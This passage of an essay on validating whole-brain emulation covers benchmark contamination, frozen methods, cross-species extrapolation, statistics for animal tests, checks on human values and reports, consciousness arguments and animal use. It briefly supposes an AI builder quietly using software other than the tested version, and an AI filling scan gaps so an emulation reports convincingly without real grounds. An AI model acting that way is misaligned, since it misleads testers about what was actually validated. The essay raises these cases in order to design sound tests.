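But new tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that widely used programming test with SWE-bench Pro because the older test was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Testers of emulations should try each new test on living animals and drop any that give inconsistent results, though this could add months to the work.

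Tests of individuality can't be entirely new, because the original animal is dead by the time the method is frozen. Testers could instead film the animal for days in many situations before the scan, then choose which parts of the film to score after the method is frozen. The builder would have to get everything right, even though the testers would analyse only a sample.

Using new animals in each round prevents builders from tuning their emulations to individual animals. Testers can afford this with flies but mostly not with mice, because mouse maps cost much more. They could save money by allowing many rounds on flies and very few on mice, but the mouse results would then rest on fewer animals and need a stricter pass mark. New animals from the same laboratory don't prevent tuning to that laboratory, so a second laboratory should raise and film some of the animals.

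Reporting only "pass" or "fail" takes testers no extra work but slows builders down, because a team whose emulated flies fail needs to know whether the flies forgot the odour or couldn't smell it. The best compromise is probably to have a separate set of practice animals, for which builders get every record and can run tests as often as they like. Builders would still get only "pass" or "fail" for the animals that count towards the result.

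Some of those animals should form a sealed final cohort that testers use only once. Testers can film these animals, preserve their brains and put off the expensive scanning until a method is good enough to be worth testing. If the method fails, the cohort can join the practice set, but the builder must wait for a new one, which might take a year or more. Funders will be tempted to let a promising team try again on the old cohort.

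Tests that interfere with the emulation's internals are the hardest to prepare for. If testers choose which neurons to silence after the emulation is frozen, there are too many possibilities for builders to cover by tuning. The male fly has 11,710 types of neuron, which makes about 69 million pairs of types. The digital sphinx couldn't take such a test because it has worm neurons instead of fly neurons. The first standard benchmarks for brain models score how well the models predict a brain's future activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to also test behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interventions.

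The hard part is silencing the same neurons in living flies, which researchers can't do for every type of neuron. Testers should also include a good share of neurons that change behaviour when silenced. Otherwise, a model that always predicted "no change" would look accurate.

If the budget is limited, the first measures to adopt would be random training, a frozen method and pass-or-fail reports. Together they add little to the cost of the flies and maps that any serious test needs. But none of them would show that a method depends on corrections people added by hand for one species.

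### The unannounced species

To find out whether a method copies brains well, testers would have to try it on an animal that its builders hadn't prepared for. Once the builders had frozen the method, the testers would announce a species and hand over scans of several individuals. The builders could make any measurements that the frozen method requires for every species, such as recording from a sample of each cell type, but couldn't adjust the method after seeing how the emulations behaved. The testers would supply the virtual body.

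A builder who had worked on fruit flies could fairly object to being tested on a squid, but a less-studied insect would be more reasonable. An AI builder would have little to draw on if few people had written about that insect's behaviour. The testers would have to film the behaviour themselves and keep the films private. They would also need to develop a body model and ways of silencing neurons, because nobody has made these tools for the animal. This could easily cost more than all the other remedies for flies combined.

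CASP's results are one reason to think the expense is justified. By 2024, AI methods predicted the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as experiments could check. Tests on proteins alone wouldn't have revealed the methods' limits on RNA, a related molecule. There they did no better than older methods, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that both kinds of method did very badly when no similar structure was already known.

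A failure would be hard to interpret. An emulation method could fail on a new insect because its principles are wrong or because it lacks data about that insect's cells. There is similar uncertainty about why AI methods do badly on RNA. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from, but RNA may also be a harder problem. Builders should be allowed to investigate and correct the method, but it would then have to be tested on another unannounced species, since they would already know about the first. A pass would be easier to interpret, and it would be much stronger evidence than another success with fruit flies.

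### What could still go wrong?

Even with every remedy, testers could see only a sample of what an emulation does. If it passed all of 300 randomly chosen situations, they could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of situations like those. But an emulation that runs for years will meet many situations, and the few it fails could include the ones that matter most. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of situation that the testers never sampled.

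Builders and testers could also share a mistake. If nobody knew that a certain neuropeptide mattered when a fly was ill, the builders would leave it out and the testers would film only healthy flies. A second team that independently rebuilt the emulation from the same scan might expose the first team's arbitrary choices, but would probably make the same mistake.

Finally, these tests evaluate only one version of the method. An AI builder that passed them with flies and mice could still use different software for a person, perhaps because it thought the new software was better. The group holding the frozen copy would itself need to run that copy on the human scan, or else treat the new version as untested. Some changes would be unavoidable because a human brain is so much larger, and each one would make the animal results weaker evidence about the human emulation.

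## How much does success in one species say about the next?

Even if an emulation method passed every test in flies, its builders would have to change it before using it on a mouse or a person. In a small animal, researchers can record much of the brain's activity and use it to set the model's parameters. In a mammal, they can record only a small share of the neurons, so they have to infer from the scan what the rest do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this inference as an unsolved problem, and Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

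Even an emulated fly that behaved perfectly would therefore help to validate a method for emulating people only if its builders had not relied on recordings that nobody could make in a human brain.

### A fly trial under human restrictions

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, then apply the results to larger brains. A trial of this plan in flies might go like this:

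1. Builders study a first group of flies in full, with wiring maps, molecular labels, recordings and experiments that switch neurons on and off. From these they develop rules for predicting how each neuron will respond to its inputs, given only a scan.
2. They freeze the rules and hand them to independent testers.
3. The testers record the brain activity and behaviour of a second group of flies, then scan the brains.
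4. One team applies the frozen rules to the new scans without seeing any recordings. Another team gets the same scans and half the recordings, and fits its models to them.
5. The testers compare both sets of emulations with the flies' behaviour and the other half of the recordings.

If the fitted emulations passed and the scan-only ones failed, the method would be useful for studying flies, but there would be almost no evidence that it could work in people.

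It isn't obvious how many recordings would make the trial fair. Researchers can record about 1.4% of a mouse's neurons at once, and the same share of a fly's brain would be about 2,000 neurons. In people they can record a few hundred neurons out of 86 billion, and that share of a fly's brain would be less than a hundredth of one neuron. But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that in artificial networks the number of recordings a model needs doesn't grow with the size of the network, and the same may be true of brains. Testers could run the human version of the trial twice, once with no recordings and once with recordings from a few hundred neurons.

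Even this trial would be too easy, because the builders learn their rules from flies and apply them to other flies, and nobody could study a first group of people so thoroughly. To match the human case more closely, builders could learn the rules from flies and apply them to zebrafish larvae. Their only fish data would be recordings from small pieces of living tissue, which is roughly what surgery provides in humans. The testers could then check the results against recordings of most of the larva's brain.

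The closest thing to such a trial so far is Lappalainen and colleagues' model of fly vision, and ruling out some wrong versions of it still required a measurement from real flies. Builders of a human emulation would face many such ambiguities, often in parts of the brain where nobody could make the measurements needed to resolve them.

### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a scan-only method works in flies, fish and mice. Before relying on it for a person, researchers would want to know that human brains resemble those animals' brains in the ways that matter. But if they understood human brains well enough to be sure of that, they would hardly need the animal tests. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

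Researchers could assume that a result in one species carries over to another unless they know of a reason why it shouldn't. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this policy, oddly, makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least about the two species.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the animal, then compare the species only at the steps where an important difference is likely. Ideally, they compare them at a late step that every earlier effect has to pass through. If the species match there, any earlier differences can't have mattered much.

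Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal humans more closely resemble. Rats, mice and humans all start breaking the poison down in a similar way. Mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans don't. In rats the product binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which also appears in human cells in a dish. Researchers could conclude that the rat was the better guide without giving anyone aflatoxin or tracing every step in a human body.

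Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer, and the open question was whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is much harder. For example, a trial might show that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, but people elsewhere might use them as fishing nets. No data exist on what people there do with the nets until someone hands them out.

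The first human emulation would be a prediction of this harder kind. Researchers could still trace part of the process in people by testing the rules learned from animals on living tissue that surgeons have removed. Khosrowi suggests a similar test for bed nets, trying the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region.

However, a slice of tissue covers only the early steps in the chain. Steel would most like to compare the later steps, in which billions of neurons interact and produce behaviour, but nobody can observe those in a human emulation until someone builds one. This matters less if the central hypothesis of emulation is right, because a model with the right wiring and the right rule for every neuron should then produce the right behaviour. Animal emulations can test that hypothesis, while human tissue can test whether the model's parts are correct for humans. A method would need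 both kinds of evidence, and there would still be little evidence from human tissue for deep parts of the brain, where surgeons rarely remove healthy tissue.

### How mouse and human brains differ

The most worrying known difference is in ion channels. *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues, 2021) measured three kinds of channel in large cortical neurons from ten mammals. According to MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals*, nine of the species, from a tiny shrew to the macaque, followed the same rule. Species with larger neurons had more densely packed channels, so a given volume of cortex contained about the same number in each. Human neurons had far fewer channels than the rule predicts. *One Disorder, Two Brains* (Travin, Anisimova and colleagues, 2026) puts the channels'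 total conductance, or how easily they let current through, at about a quarter of the predicted value for a given volume of human cortex.

A modeller who had confirmed this rule in nine species, including two species of monkey, would have had good reason to apply it to humans and would have been wrong. The human tissue came from patients with epilepsy, however, which could have affected the result. Builders could avoid the mistake by measuring the channels in each scan instead of relying on a rule, but counting them may not be enough. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* reports that sodium and potassium channels also behave differently in human and mouse neurons, although the genes for them are very similar. The molecular cause is still unknown, so nobody knows which label a scan would need to detect the difference.

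Brain wiring also differs between species. In *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022), Sahil Loomba and colleagues compared pieces of cortex from mice, macaques and people. They used human tissue that surgeons had removed to reach tumours, partly to avoid the effects of epilepsy and its treatment. Interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours, made up about 2.5 times as large a share of neurons in humans and macaques as in mice. The network of connections between interneurons was also about ten times as large in humans as in mice. According to the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Silence for thought* (2022), theoretical work suggests that such a network could help the brain hold on to recent events for longer.

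A method that consistently got the connections between interneurons wrong might seriously impair an emulated person but hardly affect an emulated mouse, because a mouse has few of these connections.

The table gives some other differences. The figures for density and the share of interneurons come from *Of mice and men*, the input figures from Loomba and colleagues, and the receptor figures from Travin and colleagues.

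| Feature | Mouse | Human | What a mouse test might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 137,600 | About 25,700 | Tracing errors that build up over longer distances |
| Interneurons as a share of cortical neurons | 12% | 30% | Wrong properties for interneurons |
| Inputs to a typical large excitatory neuron | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | Probably little |
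| Time for one common receptor to change to its adult form | 2 to 5 weeks | Several years | Errors in emulating a child or adolescent |
| Lifespan | 2 to 3 years | About 80 years | Faults that develop slowly |

Rare errors can also go unnoticed in a small brain. If a method made an average of one disastrous mistake per million neurons, a fly emulation would have an 87% chance of containing none. A mouse emulation would contain about 70, and a human one about 86,000.

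Lifespan has a similar effect. Suppose a faulty learning rule wrongly strengthened an emulation's synapses by 0.1% each month. After two years they would be about 2% too strong, which testers might never notice, but after 70 years they would be more than twice as strong as they should be. Testers could run an emulated mouse for 70 simulated years to look for such drift, but they would have no real mouse of that age to compare it with. The learning rule may also need to differ between species. *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* cites evidence that the timing of spikes affects synapses differently in human and rodent cortex.

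Genetic disorders give a rough idea of how the same fault can affect two species. The gene KCNQ3 helps make a channel that stops neurons from firing repeatedly. Travin and colleagues report that people without a working copy can have severe developmental delay and epilepsy that begins soon after birth. Mice without the gene lose about half of the current that restrains firing, but don't become severely ill. An emulated mouse might likewise tolerate an error that would cause seizures in an emulated person. But a mutation in another gene, SNAP25, made mice much sicker than the one patient they were compared with. The comparison with emulation is also imperfect, because a mouse born with a mutation can compensate for it as it develops.

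Mouse and human brains also have important similarities. In *Comparing mouse and human brains*, Wong, Chou and colleagues (2023) describe the basic patterns of inhibitory circuits in the two species as strikingly similar. Loomba and colleagues found that the balance of excitation and inhibition reaching large cortical neurons has barely changed in the 100 million years since mice and humans shared an ancestor. So there is no reason to expect a method that works in mice to fail completely in people. The danger is that it would mostly work, but with faults that tests in mice had not revealed.

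### The record of drugs tested on animals

Medicine has moved from animals to people far more often than neuroscience has. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues collected 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments first tried in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. None of the 16 treatments for mental disorders had received approval.

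Ineichen and colleagues also found 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. They compared the share of positive animal studies with the share of positive human studies for treatments with at least five animal studies. The 86% figure is compatible with the 5% because it is a different measure and excludes treatments that never reached people.

Some treatments fail for lack of money, because of manufacturing problems or in badly designed trials, as Sueur (2026), a critic of animal testing, accepts in *The 5% Problem*. The 5% is therefore not the chance that something which works in animals will work in people. The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, only 3 of 83 drugs for injuries that had gone from rodents to human trials were clear successes for the condition tested, but another 29 had approval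 for some other condition.

Some treatments had never really worked in animals either. Doctors tested nimodipine on stroke patients because animal studies seemed to show a benefit. According to the James Lind Library's *The role of systematic reviews in identifying the limitations*, two neurologists later reviewed all the animal studies together and found no benefit. Ineichen and colleagues note that stroke researchers often used young, healthy animals, whereas most patients are old and have other illnesses. An emulation method tested only on young, healthy mice could likewise work less well in the first human volunteers if they were old or dying.

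The analogy with drugs fails in two important ways, and only the first makes success in animals more likely to carry over to humans. A drug is the same chemical whoever takes it, but an emulation method takes new measurements from every brain. If humans have fewer ion channels than mice, a good enough scan will show it and the model will include it, so some differences between species should matter less for emulation than for drugs. But a drug only has to improve one condition in a body that otherwise runs itself, while an emulation has to get nearly everything right at once. Drug developers can also begin with a low dose in a few people and stop at the first sign of harm, and emulation has no obvious equivalent of a low dose.

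The drug record therefore can't supply a probability that emulation will succeed. It does show that experts have often trusted animal results too much, even with far more practice than anyone has in emulation.

### How many mice would be enough?

Suppose testers emulate $n$ mice and none of the emulations fails seriously. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes the chance 5%:

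$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 mice without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. For ten mice, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

If one of the 60 emulations failed, the upper limit would rise to nearly 8%, and testers would need 93 mice in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 5%. The rule also assumes that testers notice every serious failure. If they noticed only half of them, the limit after 60 mice with no noticed failures would be 10%.

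Mapping this many mice would be expensive. Schons expects each map after the first to cost tens of millions of dollars, so mapping 60 mice would cost at least $600 million and mapping 300 at least $3 billion. Mapping 300 flies might cost about $60 million. Running thousands of tests on one emulated mouse would be much cheaper, but it would show how reliable that emulation was, not how often the method produces a bad one.

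The limit applies only to mice like those tested. If all 60 came from one inbred strain, it might not hold for another. Travin and colleagues describe a mutation that causes severe seizures and early death in one strain of laboratory mouse and almost no visible illness in another. Testers should therefore use mice of both sexes and of different strains and ages, though they would then have few of each kind.

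The rule gives no limit for people. Ineichen and colleagues mention natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis that worked in both animals and patients. The animal studies missed a severe side effect, and testing 3,000 more mice would not have revealed it, because it comes from a virus that rodents don't have.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

If a method can't produce a working emulation of a mouse, it probably can't produce one of a person. A human brain poses nearly all the same difficulties, including deep tissue that nobody can record and neurons that are hard to trace, and it is about 1,200 times larger. But a failure is little evidence about people if it was caused by a bad virtual body or by something peculiar to one species, such as the difficulty of filming a worm as it crawls. Builders will be tempted to blame every failure on such causes, so they should have to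 show that fixing the supposed cause makes the emulation work.

Success is less informative than failure because it rules out only the flaws that would have shown up in that animal. For example, suppose a method has a 30% chance of containing a flaw that would ruin both mouse and human emulations, and an independent 30% chance of containing one that would ruin only human emulations. Before any tests, the chance that it would work in people is $0.7 \times 0.7$, or 49%. If it succeeds in so many mice that a shared flaw is practically impossible, the chance rises to 70%, and testing more mice can't raise it further. But if the method fails in mice because of a shared flaw, the chance that it would work in people drops to zero until someone fixes that flaw.

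Success in several very different animals is better evidence than repeated success in one, provided that the builders used the same method, unchanged, for all of them. A method that worked on a fly, a fish and a mouse would have handled large differences in neurons and wiring, and might be more likely to handle the differences in a human brain. But the rule about ion channels held in nine mammals before it failed in humans, and measurements of human tissue exposed the failure.

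## What about a person can no animal test?

Animals have only partial equivalents of language, values held for reasons, a life story and spoken reports of experience, so an emulation method could work perfectly in mice and still damage any of these in people. Researchers can check human ion channels in a slice of tissue, but they cannot use a slice or a mouse to test whether an emulated person would still keep a promise.

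### Language

A mouse's closest equivalent to language is its response to signals. Mice call to one another, and they can learn that one tone means food and another means a shock. If an emulated mouse reacted to both tones as its original did, testers would know that its hearing worked and that it had kept two learned associations. They would not know whether the method can copy a person's ability to combine familiar words into a new sentence.

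After a stroke, some people can no longer speak or understand sentences but still find their way around and recognise their families. An emulation method that made most of its errors in the circuits for language could likewise produce someone who passed the human version of every mouse test but could not use language.

Testers would probably notice a language fault within minutes of starting a conversation. The greater difficulty is that they need language to find most other faults, because they can't easily ask about reasons, memories or feelings without it.

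### Values held for reasons

Researchers find out what a mouse wants by offering it a choice, such as sugar water or plain water. If an emulated mouse made the same choices about as often as the original, that would show that the method had preserved some of what the mouse finds rewarding.

A person's values also involve reasons. Suppose two people have refused meat for twenty years, one because she objects to killing animals and the other because meat disgusts him. If someone offers them meat grown from cells, she may well eat it and he won't. An emulation of her that refused out of disgust would match her record of refusing meat but have the wrong values. Testers could discover this by asking about her reasons, which they can't do with a mouse.

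Helping behaviour in rats looks more like a moral value. The test case in *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment in which a hungry rat finds a companion trapped in a cage and chocolate within reach. The rat frees its companion before eating, and shares the chocolate.

Researchers disagree about why rats free trapped companions. Some think the rat just wants company, and in one experiment rats stopped helping when they couldn't interact with the freed rat afterwards. But *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug failed to free a companion but still opened the cage for chocolate, which suggests that the other's distress has to upset the helper. Habit may also play a part. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had freed a companion many times went on opening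 the cage after it was empty, though Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, found that rats opened the cage sooner for a companion than when it was empty.

A similar test on an emulated mouse could show that it still responded to another mouse's distress, but not that it cared about the other mouse for a reason. Newen and colleagues call the attitude of caring "mainly inaccessible without linguistic exchange", and instead measure how flexible and well coordinated an animal's behaviour is. On their scale from 0 to 4, rats score 2.0 for recognising what others feel and 0.4 for taking their perspective, while humans score 4 for both.

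Values are the most important thing that animals can't test, because an error in them could be serious and hard to notice. An emulated doctor might remember promising to look after her brother, be able to explain why she promised, and keep all her medical skills, but no longer feel bound by the promise. She would pass tests of reflexes, skills and memory. She might not complain either. People who lose memories can sometimes notice the gaps, but she would judge the change by her new values and might think she had become more sensible.

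### A small change that a mouse test would miss

Drugs can shift people's values slightly while leaving almost everything else unchanged. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave 86 healthy volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels in the brain. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against painful electric shocks to either themselves or a stranger.

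The researchers fitted a model to the choices. Leaving out its allowance for people minding losses more than they like gains, the value of an option that brings $\Delta m$ more money and $\Delta s$ more shocks is

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much the person minds the harm. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a $\kappa$ near 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each person has one $\kappa$ for their own shocks and another for the stranger's.

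On placebo, people minded the stranger's shocks more than their own, and would pay about 10p more to prevent each one. On levodopa this difference was no longer detectable, and people gave the stranger an average of ten more shocks over the whole experiment. The drug had no measurable effect on people's pain thresholds, moods, overall speed or how much they minded their own shocks.

Suppose an emulation method makes dopamine signals slightly too strong. Testers might measure how much food an emulated mouse gives up to avoid a shock, but that measure corresponds to the $\kappa$ for a person's own shocks, which levodopa did not measurably change. They would be more likely to catch an error in serotonin. In a parallel experiment, the drug citalopram, which strengthens serotonin signals, raised the price people put on their own shocks from 35p to 60p and on the stranger's from 44p to 73p.

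The evidence for the levodopa result is modest. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the drug did nothing, and the difference in the number of shocks alone did not meet the usual standard of evidence. A simpler task might also detect part of the problem. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, people who had to hold back to win succeeded in 65% of trials on levodopa and 54% on placebo, and researchers can give mice similar tasks. But the standard errors were 6 to 7 percentage points, so a test on a handful of emulated mice would probably miss a change of that size.

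Testing the human emulation might not solve this. Crockett and colleagues needed dozens of people to detect the average effect, but a tester would have only one person's record to compare with one emulation. The same error might also affect two people differently. In *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, Petzold, Kienast and colleagues (2019) suggest that levodopa's effect on such decisions may depend on how impulsive someone already is.

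### A life story and a sense of self

Researchers can test whether a rodent remembers what happened, where and when, and Newen and colleagues cite evidence that rats have this kind of memory. They can also test how much weight an animal gives to its own future, by offering a small reward now or a larger one later. A common formula values a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ at

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

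where $k$ measures impatience. If a mouse is indifferent between one drop of juice now and three drops after ten seconds, its $k$ is 0.2 per second. An emulation with a $k$ of 0.4 would value the three later drops at only 0.6 of a drop and take the single drop, so the test would expose the error.

A mouse may wait only because waiting has been rewarded before, without any idea of itself in the future, whereas a person can save for a child's education for eighteen years because of the sort of parent they want to be. Suppose a woman gave up medicine for music and considers it the bravest thing she ever did. Her emulation might remember the same resignation letter and first concert, and answer every factual question correctly, but think of the decision as a failure. Tests on mice can't check for this kind of error because, although mice have stable traits, nobody can ask a mouse how it came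 to have them.

For uses such as replacing a whole brain, Carboncopies requires an emulation to preserve a subjective sense of self as well as cognitive abilities. Testers could prepare to check this by recording the person telling their life story to several interviewers before the scan. People tell it differently each time, so the recordings would also show how much variation to expect from an accurate emulation.

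### Reports of experience

A mouse can't describe what it hears, but it can show how sure it is. In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice* (2021), Schmack, Bosc and colleagues trained mice to report whether they had heard a sound and then wait for a reward. The surer a mouse was, the longer it waited. The researchers counted a report as a hallucination-like perception if there had been no sound and the mouse still waited a long time. These perceptions became more common when mice were given ketamine, which can cause hallucinations in people, or when they strongly expected a sound. Schmack's later summary in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders* adds that an antipsychotic drug could prevent them.

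This would be a good test for an emulated mouse. If the emulation made confident mistakes much more often than the original mouse did, something would be wrong with its hearing or its judgement. But we rely on human reports to connect these mistakes with hallucinations. People who made more confident mistakes on a similar task also reported more hallucinations on a questionnaire. The mouse's waiting time shows that it is confident, but not how it experienced the sound or whether it experienced anything.

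An emulated person could say much more, including things nobody had thought to ask about. They might say that music sounds flat, or that they recognise their daughter but feel nothing when she comes in. Testers with a fixed list of tasks could easily miss both.

Such reports are still weak evidence that an emulation is accurate. If the AI that built the emulation filled gaps in the scan, the emulation could describe grief convincingly, like the language model trained on a diary, without the causes that would have produced those words in the original person.

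An emulation's complaints should usually count for more than its reassurances. Suppose testers think an emulation is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 95% of good emulations and 80% of bad ones would say they feel like themselves. If the emulation says this, the chance that it is good rises only to 54%. If it says that something is wrong, the chance falls to 20%. A complaint might be about the virtual body or the shock of the situation, so testers would need to investigate before concluding that the brain model is wrong.

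They could also check what causes the reports. With the person's agreement in advance, they could weaken the signals from the emulation's left hand without saying when. If the emulation is really reporting sensations from that hand, it should notice that the hand feels numb. If it goes on describing normal sensations, its reports probably have some other cause.

### A set of tests for people

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a broad set of tests for human emulations. Some compare activity in the emulated network with real brain activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. The rest are mostly standard psychological tests. The emulation should match the original person's scores even where they are low, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

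The table shows which parts researchers could try out in animals first.

| Part of the proposal | Example | Animal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity | Firing rates, synchrony, responses to stimuli | Yes, the same measures |
| Finding the way | Mazes | Yes |
| Movement | Moving pegs on a board, typing, playing an instrument | Partly: walking and reaching, but not years of practice |
| Short-term memory | Matching a figure to one seen earlier | Yes, with simple objects or smells |
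| Adapting to new rules | Sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning | Partly: learning that the rewarded choice has switched |
| Self-control | Naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour | Partly: stopping an action on a signal, which rats can do |
| Planning | Tower of London, a puzzle that takes several moves | Very limited |
| Understanding others | Working out what someone else believes | Almost none in rodents |
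| Personal memories | Recalling particular events in the person's life | Partly: a route or fear learned before the scan |
| Language | Retelling a story, finding words | None |
| Questionnaires | Self-control, mystical experiences | None |

Some people consider mystical experiences central to their lives, but the nearest animal evidence is remote. *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* describes rats that became worse at telling moving patterns from still ones after taking psilocin, the active form of the psilocybin in magic mushrooms. People on psilocybin made similar mistakes, and those who made more of them reported stronger effects. The rats' task measures a change in vision, and doesn't show whether they found anything meaningful.

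Tests for people have decades of data on how consistent their results are, which most animal tests lack. But researchers have not agreed on which tests an emulation needs or what scores would be good enough. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". None of the tasks they describe directly measures whether a person would keep a commitment when doing so required a sacrifice. Testers could add a task for this by asking the person before the scan which commitments matter most to them, why, and what would change their mind, then asking the emulation the same questions and giving it some new dilemmas.

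Linssen and Koene warn that uploading could itself change someone's personality, needs, desires and goals. A person without a biological body might reasonably stop caring about exercise, or start caring a great deal about who controls the computer they run on. Testers would have to decide whether a new goal was a sensible response to a new life or a fault in the copy.

Linssen and Koene suggest running the first tests straight after the upload, before the person has had time to change. This would help, but it conflicts with Sandberg and Bostrom's warning that an emulation might need months to learn to use its body. Testers could ask about values immediately and test movement later. Animals offer little guidance, because an emulated mouse presumably wouldn't know it had been uploaded.

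### Would an emulated mouse feel anything?

An emulated mouse could pass every test without our knowing whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that mouse. Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that even a complete physical description of a living mouse doesn't seem to settle whether it is conscious, and that nobody has a "consciousness meter".

Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument for applying this to emulations. In its thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the all-silicon version has no experiences, the person's experiences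 must have disappeared during the replacement.

If the experiences vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch a rich experience on and off, which Chalmers considers very implausible. If they faded instead, then halfway through the replacement a man called Joe might watch a basketball game and exclaim about the bright red uniforms while seeing only a faint pink. Joe would be rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, and he couldn't find out. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experiences most likely remain throughout. He presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

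A sceptic can reply that Joe's sincerity is no evidence. The chips guarantee that he will say the same words whatever he experiences, so anyone who doubts that chips can support consciousness has no reason to trust those words. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen offers a reply that doesn't require experiences to fade. Mogensen considers its greatest weakness to be its dependence on an assumption about the holistic structure of the brain activity behind consciousness.

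Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only a system whose parts do exactly what the original parts did, at a fine enough level of detail. Passing behavioural tests doesn't establish that a system meets this condition, since the simulated fly walked using a worm's wiring.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is more sceptical about emulation. According to the biological theory of consciousness, experience depends on the particular machinery of brains, including how they convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, however accurate it was.

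One argument for this theory, from the philosopher Ned Block, uses an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. Asked for all the letters, they can name only three or four. But if a cue given after the letters disappear tells them which row to report, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. They seem to have consciously seen all twelve without being able to report them all. Block argues that theories defining consciousness by the information available for reporting or reasoning can't explain this. Philosophers dispute that interpretation, and Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory is still a live possibility. If Block is right, even an honest and accurate emulated person could not report everything they experienced.

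Mandelbaum also objects that a wiring map leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, which strongly affect mood and motivation. A copy made from the map alone might be sluggish even if its original was energetic. Mandelbaum suspects that without feelings it might have no desires, and so might do nothing. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that supporters of emulation have long expected to need more than wiring. Hanson adds that an emulation by definition responds as its original would, so it would work and learn as if it had desires. A commenter objects that Mandelbaum was writing about copies made from wiring alone, which might not behave like their originals.

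Animal tests can help with the behavioural part of this dispute. If a mouse emulated from wiring alone never ate, and adding neuromodulators made it eat, Mandelbaum would have been right about wiring maps, and builders would know what to add. But under the biological theory, the improved mouse could eat, explore and avoid shocks exactly as the original did without feeling anything, so no result from these tests could refute the theory.

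Researchers could mistake an unconscious emulation for a conscious one, or the reverse. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes the worry that researchers who can't tell when an artificial mind becomes conscious might unknowingly cause suffering on a huge scale, and so be unable to stop it. Long before anyone tried to emulate a person, people would face the moral question of what they owe to an emulated mouse that might feel pain.

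## Is it acceptable to create and test emulated animals?

To validate an emulation method, researchers would train, record and kill living animals, then run emulations that may or may not feel anything. The law protects some of the animals but none of the emulations.

### How many living animals, and what protects them?

Published studies give a rough idea of how many animals are involved. Randi and colleagues' worm study and Linneweber and colleagues' fly study each examined just over 100 animals, and the two studies of how genetically identical mice come to differ each used about 40.

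Validation would take more animals. To show that fewer than 5% of mouse emulations fail seriously, testers would have to emulate 60 mice without a failure. If half the attempts to record and preserve a mouse went wrong, they would use 120. Another 40 to check that the training worked, and 20 for builders to practise on, would bring the total to 180. Showing that fewer than 1% fail seriously would take about 660. More flies would die, mostly without being scanned. If testers silenced 50 pairs of neuron types, and compared 20 altered flies with 20 ordinary ones for each pair, that step alone would use 2,000 flies.

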